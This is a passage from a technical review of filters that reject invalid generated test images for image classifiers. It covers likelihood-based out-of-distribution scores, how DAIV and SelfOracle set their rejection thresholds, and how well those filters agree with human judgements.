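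Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar expression for the Glow with a fixed volume term by approximating its log-density to second order around the shared mean. The variances of the three colour channels, summed over pixel positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Every channel varies less in SVHN, and the formula multiplies each difference in variance by a positive number, so it predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained weights are. They summarise this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

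Two further predictions of the explanation held up. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets. Under a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, the datasets' likelihoods followed the order predicted from their variances, with SVHN highest. The derivation is crude, however, because it assumes equal means and uncorrelated pixels, and it covers only the fixed-volume model, not PixelCNN or the VAE.

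Smooth regions also need few bits under PixelCNN++, as they do under any model that predicts pixels from their neighbours. Salimans and colleagues found that a version restricted to a window of 15 by 8 pixels still reached 3.03 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 2.92 for the full model, although its samples had no global structure. Local texture therefore accounts for most of the likelihood, and the presence of a recognisable animal for very little. This may be why PixelCNN++ accepted every MNIST test that DeepXplore made with its blackout transformation.

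### Density depends on the coordinates

Let $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, so that every value has density 1 and none is more of an outlier than another. Now record $y=x^2$ instead. The density of $y$ is

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}},$$

which is 5 at $y=0.01$ and about 0.56 at $y=0.81$. The first point is now nine times as dense as the second, though the only change is in how someone wrote the numbers down. If 784 independent pixels go through the same change, an image with brightness 0.1 everywhere gains a lead of about 1,720 nats over one with brightness 0.9. Cameras and image formats apply nonlinear brightness curves too, so this is not a far-fetched operation.

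Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, develop this into a general objection. They argue that an invertible change in how an object is represented should not affect whether it is an outlier, but such a change can affect its density. They prove that for nearly any ranking of points by density, some change of coordinates produces it. They also prove that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests use the same densities, so they have the same problem.

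One of their examples uses ordinary pixel space. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Anyone would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so the two have equal density, and only the dark grey pixels count as outliers under a density test.

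The argument shows that even a perfect density model can fail, but it doesn't predict that house numbers will score higher than photographs. It also applies less directly to PixelCNN++, which assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, because relabeling those values doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit and reply that any way of dividing inputs into discrete values is itself arbitrary. That is true, but a tester comparing images in one fixed format still needs the other explanations to understand which images score well.

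### Errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), blame the fitted model instead. If no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers a density of zero, so a high density must be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh object to the premise, because even slight Gaussian noise would make the two distributions overlap. This objection seems weak in practice, since with slight noise the true density at a house number would still be tiny.

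The error could be too small to affect training noticeably. Suppose one millionth of the probability in a perfect model of the photographs were moved to house numbers, distributed as in an SVHN model. The log-likelihood of each photograph would fall by only a millionth of a nat. Each house number would get its density under the SVHN model divided by a million, a loss of 13.8 nats, or about 0.006 bits per dimension. A Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so they would score about 2.06 under the mixture, still far better than any model in these experiments scored on CIFAR-10. Neither a training set of 50,000 photographs nor a few thousand generated samples would be likely to reveal the flaw. Typicality and model error are therefore compatible explanations, because a tiny misplaced share of probability can have a very high density and almost never appear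 in a sample.

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) makes the related argument that many different models fit the same training data, and any single one is unreliable outside it. Averaging several models should help if their errors are independent. But when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glow models with different starting weights, the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 barely changed, so models of the same design appear to share whatever error there is.

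### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Because simple images score well under almost any image model, one repair is to subtract the score that a second, more general model gives:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Ren and colleagues propose this in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They train the background model $p_{\theta_0}$ on copies of the training images with randomly altered pixels. The alterations damage the meaningful content more than the background, so both models should predict the background about equally well, and the background's contribution should cancel in the ratio. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which also cancels.

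Using a background model requires an assumption about what invalid inputs look like, and so does using plain likelihood. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that plain likelihood is the optimal score if out-of-distribution data are uniform, which for raw pixels means television static. With a background model, the assumed invalid inputs are closer to damaged training images. According to *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), the background model also adds a second round of training and two settings to tune.

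That paper's own correction uses an ordinary image compressor in place of the background model. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size of the image in bits, the score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

with high values suggesting an unfamiliar image. A house number costs the CIFAR-10 model few bits, but it also compresses well, so the correction takes away most of its advantage.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares these scores for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. The values are AUCs, and the last row is the mean over all eight unfamiliar datasets in the comparison.

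| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Mean of eight | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Both repairs fix the MNIST failure, but each fails on something that plain likelihood handled. The complexity correction does no better than guessing on noise, probably because noise compresses so badly that subtracting $L(x)$ cancels its poor likelihood. On average it does worse than no correction. Test generators that alter raw pixels tend to add noise and rarely produce anything as clean as an MNIST digit, so plain likelihood may be the safer filter for them. It would work poorly on inputs from a generator that removes detail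 or contrast.

### Two-sided tests

The typicality argument leads to a different repair, which is to reject images with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues take a batch of $M$ images and compute

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|.$$

They estimate the entropy $H$ as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the limit on $\hat\epsilon$, they draw many random batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and choose a value that $\hat\epsilon$ stays below for about 99% of these batches.

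For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches with two images and 100% of those with ten, while flagging 1% of genuine CIFAR-10 batches. Batches are easier to tell apart than single images because averaging reduces the effect of random variation between images. A validity filter, however, has to judge one image at a time. A tester could run the test on a batch of generated inputs, but the result would apply to the test generator's output as a whole and would not identify the invalid images.

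Sometimes even large batches don't help. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces, almost the same distribution of likelihoods as FashionMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces. No threshold on likelihood, one-sided or two-sided, can separate images whose likelihoods coincide. The upper limit can also cause the test to reject more valid inputs. For example, a plain, cleanly written 1 may have an unusually high likelihood because it is simple.

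### Likelihood from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Rewriting this process as a smooth, reversible path between noise and image, called the probability flow, makes it possible to calculate a likelihood much as for a normalising flow. Researchers have recently examined whether these stronger models remove the problem.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood itself is sound, but that properties of image space make it a bad score there. They use a pre-trained encoder to turn each image into features, then compute the diffusion likelihood of those features. They report that this performs on par with the best existing methods. Järve and colleagues investigate the same idea with features from ResNet-18, a standard image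 classifier.

These results are consistent with the coordinate argument, since an encoder is a choice of coordinates that also discards information. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ranking can be arbitrarily wrong even when the features contain only relevant information, so good performance with one encoder doesn't guarantee it with another. In a test filter, the encoder might also discard the noise or distortion that makes a generated image invalid.

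Other researchers still work with pixels. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the typicality test to single images, using a bound on the diffusion likelihood, and reports significant gains against SVHN and constant images. Some diffusion-based detectors do not rely on likelihood alone. *EigenScore* (2025) bases its score on covariance, and *DUO* (2026) uses two different readouts.

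Most of this research measures how well a score separates one dataset from another. Test generators usually produce altered copies of familiar images, which are likely to be harder to separate. The closest case in the typicality experiments is CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10 but belong to other classes. The test flagged only about 20% of the CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

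## How the rejection threshold is chosen

A score only ranks inputs, so a tester has to choose the threshold at which the filter starts to reject them. A stricter threshold rejects more valid inputs but accepts fewer invalid ones. The tester could find a good compromise by measuring both errors on generated inputs that people have already judged, but the filter is mainly meant to avoid the need for those judgements. DAIV and SelfOracle each rely on an assumption instead.

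### Surrogate invalid sets

Dola and colleagues use a second dataset as a stand-in for invalid inputs. Its images must have the same dimensions as the valid ones but show unrelated categories. DAIV's VAE scores both sets of images, and a program tries a range of thresholds drawn from the combined scores. The program computes the F-measure for detecting the stand-in images at each threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest value.

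Suppose five valid images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five surrogate images score 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Rejecting everything below 6 catches all five surrogates and loses one valid image, for an F-measure of 0.91. Rejecting everything below 3 loses no valid images but misses one surrogate, for an F-measure of 0.89, so the rule gives a threshold of 6. Now suppose there are four valid images at each of the five valid scores, and the surrogates are unchanged. Rejecting everything below 6 now loses four valid images and the F-measure drops to 0.71, while a threshold of 3 still gives 0.89, so the rule gives a threshold of 3. The larger valid set changes the threshold even though the model and the kinds of image are the same.

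The table gives the results for DAIV's VAE and for PixelCNN++ with the same rule.

| Model | Valid set | Surrogate invalid set | F-measure | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.99 | 0.3% | 1.42% |
| VAE | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 2.4% | 6.19% |
| PixelCNN++ | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.99 | 0.14% | 0.56% |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 2% | 10.66% |

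These rates may be slightly optimistic even for clothing and photographs, because the team also used the F-measure to choose among several VAE designs for SVHN. A bigger problem is that test generators don't produce images of clothing.

A VAE trained on digits reconstructs a shirt badly because the shirt fills hundreds of pixels that are black in almost every digit image. A test generator usually starts from a real digit and adds a patch of noise or a faint grey background. Most of the image still looks like the training data, and its score will often fall between those of clean digits and clothing. The sweep contains no such images, so it can't show which of them a person could still read. It places the threshold where the scores of the worst-reconstructed digits meet those of the best-reconstructed clothes. DAIV's rule depends on digits becoming unreadable at that same score. The F-measure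 of 0.99 is not evidence of this, because it only measures how well the threshold separates digits from clothing.

A surrogate that is too similar to the valid images can leave the rule without a usable threshold. Riccio and Tonella followed the published advice when they chose CelebA's celebrity faces, resized to match, as the surrogate for ImageNet. Faces share many low-level features with other photographs, and the VAE reconstructed many of them well. Their scores overlapped so much with those of the valid images that DAIV could not find an effective threshold. Riccio and Tonella therefore recommend a surrogate whose features also differ from those of the valid set, which makes it easier to detect and probably even less like a slightly damaged test image.

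### SelfOracle's false-alarm rate

The tester chooses how often SelfOracle may reject familiar images. SelfOracle then fits a curve to those images' reconstruction errors and uses it to find the threshold that matches this rate, so it needs no invalid examples.

Stocco and colleagues developed this rule for a monitor in simulated driving. The monitor watches the images from the car's front camera and should raise an alarm early enough for a driver or a backup system to prevent a crash. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions that might cause one, so the team calibrated the monitor on normal driving alone:

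1. The autoencoder reconstructs the training images, and the program records the mean squared error $d$ for each.
2. The program fits a Gamma distribution to these errors by maximum likelihood. Its density is
$$f(d)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,d^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta d},$$
where $\alpha$ controls the shape and $\beta$ the scale.
3. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$. The threshold is $\theta=F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution, so a fraction $\epsilon$ of the fitted curve lies above $\theta$.

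For one VAE, the fit gave $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=392$, which means an average error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

The argument for a Gamma distribution is that the sum of the squared pixel errors is roughly Gamma if each error is normally distributed. It is exactly Gamma if the errors are also independent and have equal variances, and $\alpha$ is then half the number of errors. An $\alpha$ of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent errors, but a camera image has thousands of pixels, so the real errors must be strongly correlated or a few pixels must dominate the total. The curve matched the histogram well, but this is an empirical result for those images and may not hold for others.

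Stocco and colleagues tested the thresholds on new simulated drives, which they divided into windows of about three seconds. The table gives their totals for the VAE across three driving networks.

| Chosen rate | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in unusual conditions | Crashes and road departures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

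(In the paper's introduction, the 77% appears beside a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the setting that reached 77% had a rate of 4.6%.)

In normal conditions, the observed rate was close to the chosen rate when that was set to 5%, but only a fifth of it when it was set to 1%. Some of the gap may arise because the monitor averages the errors of recent images and compares the average with the threshold, whereas a test filter has only a single image.

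The unusual conditions were darkness, rain, snow and fog, and a false alarm there means that the VAE raised an alarm but the car drove on safely. The false-alarm rate was well above the chosen rate, which Stocco and colleagues expected because these drives differ from the training data. Generated tests also differ from the training data, so a filter set to reject 1% of training images could reject a much higher percentage of valid generated tests.

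The chosen false-alarm rate also does not show how many invalid inputs the filter accepts. Two autoencoders can have the same false-alarm rate on digits while one accepts 5% of unreadable images and the other 50%.

### Far into the tail

When Riccio and Tonella used SelfOracle as a test filter, they set the false-alarm rate to 0.01% because nearly all images in the original datasets are valid by construction. Stocco and colleagues had found that SelfOracle, used as a monitor for self-driving cars, predicted almost nothing at rates below 1% and became "useless". A lenient threshold is easier to defend for a test filter, since accepting an invalid image wastes a developer's time, while a missed warning in a car can lead to a crash.

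MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a rate of 0.01% leaves about six of them beyond the threshold. Six images are too few to show whether the curve has the right shape there. The threshold depends almost entirely on the fitted tail, and the choice of curve matters more the further out it lies. Take the driving example again and suppose that the errors really follow a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The two curves look alike in a histogram, but the Gamma thresholds would give these false-alarm rates:

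| Rate chosen with the Gamma curve | Threshold | Actual rate if errors are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.044% |

At the lowest setting, the filter would reject about 26 of the 60,000 familiar images, more than four times as many as intended. The 20 extra rejections hardly matter. The uncertain position of the threshold matters more, because corrupted but readable images may have errors in this range.

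A tester can set the threshold without fitting a curve by sorting the reconstruction errors of held-out valid images and choosing, for example, the 99th percentile. Held-out images are better for this than training images, whose errors may be too small because the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct them. With 10,000 held-out images, a false rejection rate of 1% leaves 100 images above the threshold, which is enough for a reasonable estimate, but a rate of 0.01% leaves only one, which is too few.

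With such different calibration, it is not surprising that DAIV and SelfOracle disagree about some of the same images.

### Thresholds from human labels

The most direct method is to have people judge some of the generated images. Ghobari and colleagues used this method in their comparison of filters to set the threshold for a VAE's reconstruction error. They labelled a sample of generated images, moved the threshold in steps of 0.001, and kept the value that classified the most images in the sample correctly. The samples contained 25%, 50% or 75% of each dataset, and even the smallest sample of power-grid photographs had about 1,600 images.

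Two people labelled these photographs after about three hours of training. They disagreed on roughly 13% of the images, which the team discarded. Neither could tell whether an altered photograph still showed a defect, such as a cracked insulator, so experts at the industrial partner reviewed every image the labellers had passed. Labelling digits takes less work because anyone can read them.

Choosing a single threshold probably takes far fewer labels. If a filter wrongly accepts 6% of invalid images, an estimate from 100 invalid images will typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but it measures errors on the kind of image the filter has to reject, which thousands of clothing images cannot do. Discarding images that people disagree about makes the filter look more accurate than it is, because those images are likely to be near the boundary between valid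 and invalid.

Maximising accuracy can also produce a poor threshold when one class is much larger than the other. In the same comparison, people judged 80.7% of the altered CIFAR-10 images valid, so a filter that accepts every image is 80.7% accurate. If the score only weakly separates valid from invalid images, the most accurate threshold may reject almost nothing.

Ghobari and colleagues conclude that thresholds do not generalise across datasets, because the scores vary too much from one to another. Their power-grid images are 512 by 320 pixels and their CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32, and the contents also differ. Image detail, the size of the VAE and the scale of the pixel values all affect reconstruction error, so an error of 0.05 may be ordinary for one dataset and extreme for another. Retraining the VAE can shift the scores even on the same data. A threshold may also fail to carry over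 between test generators. For example, one calibrated on images with added snow may be wrong for images from a decoder, where the typical fault is a meaningless shape with smooth edges. Calibrating on human labels removes the need for a surrogate, but it still assumes that future tests will resemble the labelled sample.

Sometimes no threshold can separate valid inputs from invalid ones. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a tool that lets the user set a limit on an image-quality score to separate errors under plausible conditions from errors caused by invalid inputs. One of the tool's scores, KID (kernel Inception distance), compares the features of altered images with those of unaltered ones. In some examples, images that people could identify had the same KID score as images they could not, so any limit on that score accepts both or rejects both.

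### How the share of invalid tests changes the result

Even if a filter's two error rates are exactly right, they don't determine how many invalid tests remain after filtering. That also depends on how many the test generator produced. Let $\pi$ be the invalid share before filtering, $a$ the share of valid tests wrongly rejected, and $b$ the share of invalid tests wrongly accepted. The invalid share of the tests that the filter keeps is

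$$\frac{\pi b}{\pi b+(1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

DAIV's rates for SVHN are $a=2.4\%$ and $b=6.19\%$. If 100 of 1,000 tests are invalid, the filter keeps about 6 of them and 878 valid tests, so 0.7% of the kept tests are invalid. If 900 are invalid, it keeps about 56 of them and 98 valid tests, so 36% of the kept tests are invalid.

| Invalid tests among 1,000 | Valid tests rejected | Invalid tests kept | Invalid share of kept tests | F-measure |
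|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 22 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 278 | 17 | 17 | 2.4% | 0.94 |
| 500 | 12 | 31 | 6% | 0.96 |
| 900 | 2 | 56 | 36% | 0.97 |

The middle row corresponds to Dola and colleagues' calibration data, which combined 26,032 valid test images from SVHN with 10,000 invalid ones from CIFAR-10. About 28% of the mixture was therefore invalid, and at that proportion their error rates reproduce the published F-measure of 0.94. With the same filter and error rates, the F-measure ranges from 0.43 to 0.97 depending on the proportion of invalid tests. It is highest in the last row, even though more than a third of the kept tests there are invalid. This is because the F-measure reflects how well the filter detects invalid tests and does not count valid tests that are correctly kept. In the first row, most of the 33 rejected tests are valid.

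The mixture also affects which threshold has the best F-measure. If $T$ is the number of correctly rejected tests, $R$ the number of all rejected tests and $P$ the number of invalid tests, then

$$F=\frac{2T}{P+R}.$$

If a slightly stricter threshold rejects $m$ more tests, of which a fraction $q$ are invalid, the numerator of the F-measure grows by $2qm$ and the denominator by $m$, so the F-measure improves only if $q>F/2$. At the best threshold, therefore, about half of the tests with that score, or slightly fewer, are invalid. In the example with ten images, going from a threshold of 3 to 6 rejects one more surrogate and one more valid image, so $q$ is 0.5 and the F-measure rises. With four valid images at each score, $q$ is 0.2 and the F-measure falls. A tester would need a stricter threshold than the one chosen on the calibration data if their generator produces mostly invalid images,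 and a more lenient one if it rarely produces them.

The share of invalid inputs can vary widely even with a single test generator. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, assessors accepted as valid 44% of the failing MNIST images from an unrestricted search and 80% of those from a search that one setting kept nearer the centre of the latent space. If DAIV's SVHN rates applied to both batches, 7.5% of the images it kept from the first would be invalid, compared with 1.6% from the second.

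Rare events cause the same difficulty for driving monitors. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle's VAE raised 1,432 alarms in unusual conditions, and only 405 of them preceded a crash or a departure from the road. The monitor raised no alarm in 88% of the safe windows, but safe windows were so much more common than unsafe ones that nearly three quarters of the alarms were false.

All of these calculations use the 6.19% acceptance rate for photographs of animals and vehicles. DAIV may well accept a larger share of damaged house numbers, which would make the filter less effective than calculated.

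### What a test report should state

A count of "valid failures" means little unless the reader knows how the tester chose the threshold and which data they used to calibrate it. For DAIV, the tester should name the surrogate invalid set and give its size relative to the valid set. For SelfOracle, they should give the false-alarm rate and the number of images used to fit the curve. They should also describe the images used to measure both error rates and state which class is the positive one in any F-measure.

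People should also judge a random sample of the tests the filter kept. This measures the share of invalid tests among them directly, without a surrogate or an assumed value of $\pi$. If they judge 50 kept tests and find none invalid, the true share is below 6% with about 95% confidence. A second sample, from the rejected tests, gives an estimate of how many valid failures the filter discarded.

The report should also give the results at several thresholds. This takes almost no extra computation, because the program only has to compare the same scores with new limits. Stocco and colleagues report two settings and the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds, and Riccio and Tonella include results for other SelfOracle thresholds in the data published with their study. The choice of threshold hardly matters if 290 failures pass the filter at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 300 pass at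 0.01%. If only 40 pass at 5%, the number of failures depends mainly on the threshold, and developers should look at some of the 260 images that only the stricter threshold rejects before relying on either count.

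## How well the filters agree with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella's 2022 study is the main test of whether DAIV and SelfOracle reject the images that people would reject. In its published counts, about 90% of the judged images were valid, so a filter that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often than either DAIV or SelfOracle did. Later papers still cite the study's main figure, 78% accuracy, as evidence of high agreement.

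### How the study collected its verdicts

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus until each had produced 100 images that an MNIST classifier got wrong and 100 that an SVHN classifier got wrong, all with an intended label of 5. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images, every tool except DeepJanus made 20 images of pizza. Riccio and Tonella left DeepJanus out because they found no vector representation that worked for complex photographs. A test generator would have reported all 1,080 images as failures.

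They gave the two filters' VAEs almost identical architectures, so the verdicts differ mainly because of the scores and the thresholds.

The human verdicts, two for each image, came from 220 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the digit datasets, each person picked one of the ten digits or marked the image as not a handwritten digit or house number. For ImageNet, the choices were pizza, the class the network had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

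An image counted as valid if both people picked a class, and as invalid if both said it showed nothing from the domain. As described, this rule does not require them to pick the same class, so an image that one person read as a 5 and the other as a 6 would count as valid, even though probably no one could label it confidently.

The two people disagreed about 166 images, which the team dropped. Of these, 134 came from SVHN, whose small, blurry photographs are hard to read even before a tool alters them.

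### What 78% accuracy means

Accuracy here is the share of images on which the filter and the people gave the same verdict. The table breaks it down by dataset and test generator. The third column is also the accuracy of a filter that accepts every image.

| Dataset | Test generator | Valid according to people | DAIV's accuracy | SelfOracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 11% | 16% |
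| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 46% | 75% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 39% | 38% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 90% | 90% |
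| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither filter beats accepting everything in any row. The best they do is tie, which happens when they accept everything or nearly everything themselves.

The 78% is the mean of six averages, one for each filter on each dataset. In their conference slides, Riccio and Tonella split it into 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle. According to the same slides, people judged 88% of the images valid, so a filter that accepted every image would have scored 88% on the same scale.

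Accuracy is most clearly misleading on ImageNet, where both filters accepted all 70 images on which people agreed. People called 64 of these valid, so each filter's accuracy, averaged over the four tools, was 87%, the best result for either filter on any dataset.

Riccio and Tonella treated a filter as matching people if Fisher's exact test found no significant difference between the number of images each called valid, and the size of the difference was negligible. This compares totals, so it doesn't measure whether the filter and people agreed on individual images. A filter that rejected ten valid images and accepted ten invalid ones would match the human total exactly, despite misjudging all 20 images.

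### Which images the filters rejected

The totals below are sums of the paper's published counts for each tool and dataset. The paper does not report these totals.

| People's verdict | Filter's verdict | SelfOracle | DAIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (819) | Accepted | 712 | 603 |
| Valid (819) | Wrongly rejected | 107 | 216 |
| Invalid (95) | Rejected | 29 | 40 |
| Invalid (95) | Wrongly accepted | 66 | 55 |

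People judged 79% of the images that SelfOracle rejected to be valid, and 84% of those that DAIV rejected. SelfOracle agreed with people on 81% of the 914 images and DAIV on 70%. A filter that accepted every image would have agreed with them on 89.6%.

SelfOracle correctly rejected 29 images, all of which DeepJanus had made from SVHN. It also rejected all 46 valid images in that batch, and the only image it accepted was invalid. DAIV rejected the whole batch. DAIV's only other correct rejections were SVHN images from DeepXplore, where it rejected 10 of 16 invalid images (63%) and 31 of 52 valid ones (60%). So even in the batches where the filters caught invalid images, they rejected valid ones at about the same rate. They seem to have detected that a tool's output looked unlike the training data, with almost no ability to tell which of its images people could read.

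On MNIST, DAIV rejected 138 images and SelfOracle rejected 60, and people judged all of them valid. The filters did worst on DeepXplore's batch, which contained 75 valid images and 18 invalid ones. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the valid images, which raised the invalid share of the batch from 19% to 55%. DAIV raised it to 64%.

A different threshold could not have fixed this disagreement. SelfOracle accepted all 18 invalid images and rejected 60 of the 75 valid ones, so every invalid image had a smaller reconstruction error than those 60. At most 15 valid images can therefore have scored better than an invalid one. This limits SelfOracle's AUC to at most 0.20, and the same reasoning gives at most 0.13 for DAIV, so both filters would have been more accurate on these images if their verdicts had been reversed.

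DeepXplore's lighting transformation, which brightens or darkens the whole image, is probably the cause. Riccio and Tonella report that it turned some seeds almost completely white or black. A VAE trained on digits should reconstruct a nearly black image easily, since most of every training image is black. This would explain why the filters accepted the darkened images, but not why they accepted the white ones, if any were among the 18.

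The error rates are also far from those expected from the calibration data. DAIV's calibration rates come from Dola and colleagues. Riccio and Tonella trained their own copies, reusing Dola and colleagues' designs and surrogates.

| Filter and dataset | Wrongly rejected in calibration | Wrongly rejected here | Wrongly accepted in calibration | Wrongly accepted here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV, MNIST | 0.3% | 30% | 1.42% | 100% |
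| DAIV, SVHN | 2.4% | 26% | 6.19% | 43% |
| SelfOracle, MNIST | 0.01% (chosen) | 13% | not measured | 100% |
| SelfOracle, SVHN | 0.01% (chosen) | 16% | not measured | 59% |

Some of these numbers support only limited conclusions, because the study covered one class per dataset and contained few invalid images. Only 19 of the MNIST images were invalid, and nearly a third of all the invalid images came from one tool on one dataset. A filter can be more useful when a test generator produces many invalid images, but only if it rejects them more readily than valid images from the same tool. The study found hardly any evidence that these filters do.

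The figures for one batch are also inconsistent. In the counts, SelfOracle accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz digits on which people agreed, but in another table in the paper, it accepted only 85% of the 100 digits in the batch. If the second figure is right, SelfOracle wrongly rejected another 14 or 15 valid images.

### Grey digits, traced house numbers and patchworks

Three kinds of image account for much of the disagreement.

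DeepXplore and DLFuzz often produce readable digits on a slightly grey background. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people called valid, while SelfOracle, by the published counts, rejected none of them. DAIV's heavy penalty for small background errors probably explains part of the difference. SelfOracle's very lenient threshold may explain the rest, but the study can't separate the two effects.

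DeepJanus traces a house number and redraws it in black and white. Both VAEs reconstruct these drawings badly because they were trained on colour photographs. People agreed on 76 of the drawings, recognising a house number in 46 and finding the other 30 unreadable. The unreadable drawings are unsurprising, since the tracing method was designed for a white digit on a black background and these photographs contain shadows, coloured walls and parts of neighbouring digits.

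For the ImageNet classifier, Sinvad searched the latent space of BigGAN, a large image-generating network. Both filters accepted all 20 of Sinvad's images, but people agreed on whether an image was valid for only 10 of them, and called 4 of those invalid. Some of the images are patchworks of fur, crust, foliage and similar textures that form no object. The VAEs reconstructed these well because ImageNet is so varied that they had learned to rebuild almost any texture.

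The filters reject too much in the first two cases and too little in the third. Riccio and Tonella attribute all three to the same difference: people check whether an image means something in the domain, while the filters check whether its low-level features match the training data. This explanation fits the evidence well. A tester who defines validity by the training distribution could defend rejecting grey digits and traced house numbers, but not accepting patchworks or almost blank digits, which no training distribution is likely to contain.

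The two filters can also give different results, largely because they set their thresholds in different ways. SelfOracle accepted 99% of DeepXplore's SVHN images, while DAIV accepted only 51%.

### Proposed repairs

Riccio and Tonella suggest training the VAE on copies of the training images with imperceptible noise added. This should help with the grey digits, because the training data would then include small deviations in the background. It seems unlikely to help with traced house numbers, which differ from photographs in every pixel, and it can't make an ImageNet VAE reject more patchworks. They also suggest giving the filter information about meaning, possibly collected from people. That addresses the cause, but it loses the main advantage of these filters, which is that nobody has to look at the images.

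They also recommend changes to the test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz either don't limit how far an image can move from its seed or limit only each step, so many small steps can add up to an unreadable image. A limit on the total distance would prevent this. Among the tools that use generative models, Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside the generating network within the range seen in training, and Sinvad does not. Both used BigGAN for ImageNet, and people agreed that all 20 Feature Perturbations images were valid. The constraint could plausibly explain the difference from Sinvad's results, although the two tools also alter different parts of the network.

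### Combining image measures with human labels

Ghobari and colleagues follow the suggestion of using human verdicts with HiL-TV, a method that trains a classifier to predict whether people would accept an altered image. The classifier's input is 13 numbers rather than the image itself, and 12 of them compare the altered image with the original. Some of these are computed from pixels, such as structural similarity and visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's information survives in the altered image. Others compare the features that pre-trained networks extract from the two images. The thirteenth is a VAE's reconstruction error for the altered image.

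The method works as a loop:

1. People label a sample of image pairs as valid or invalid, and the program trains the classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels every remaining pair about which its confidence is above a chosen limit.
3. When no more pairs reach the limit, a person labels a small random batch of those that are left.
4. The program retrains the classifier with all the labels so far and returns to the second step, until every pair has a label.

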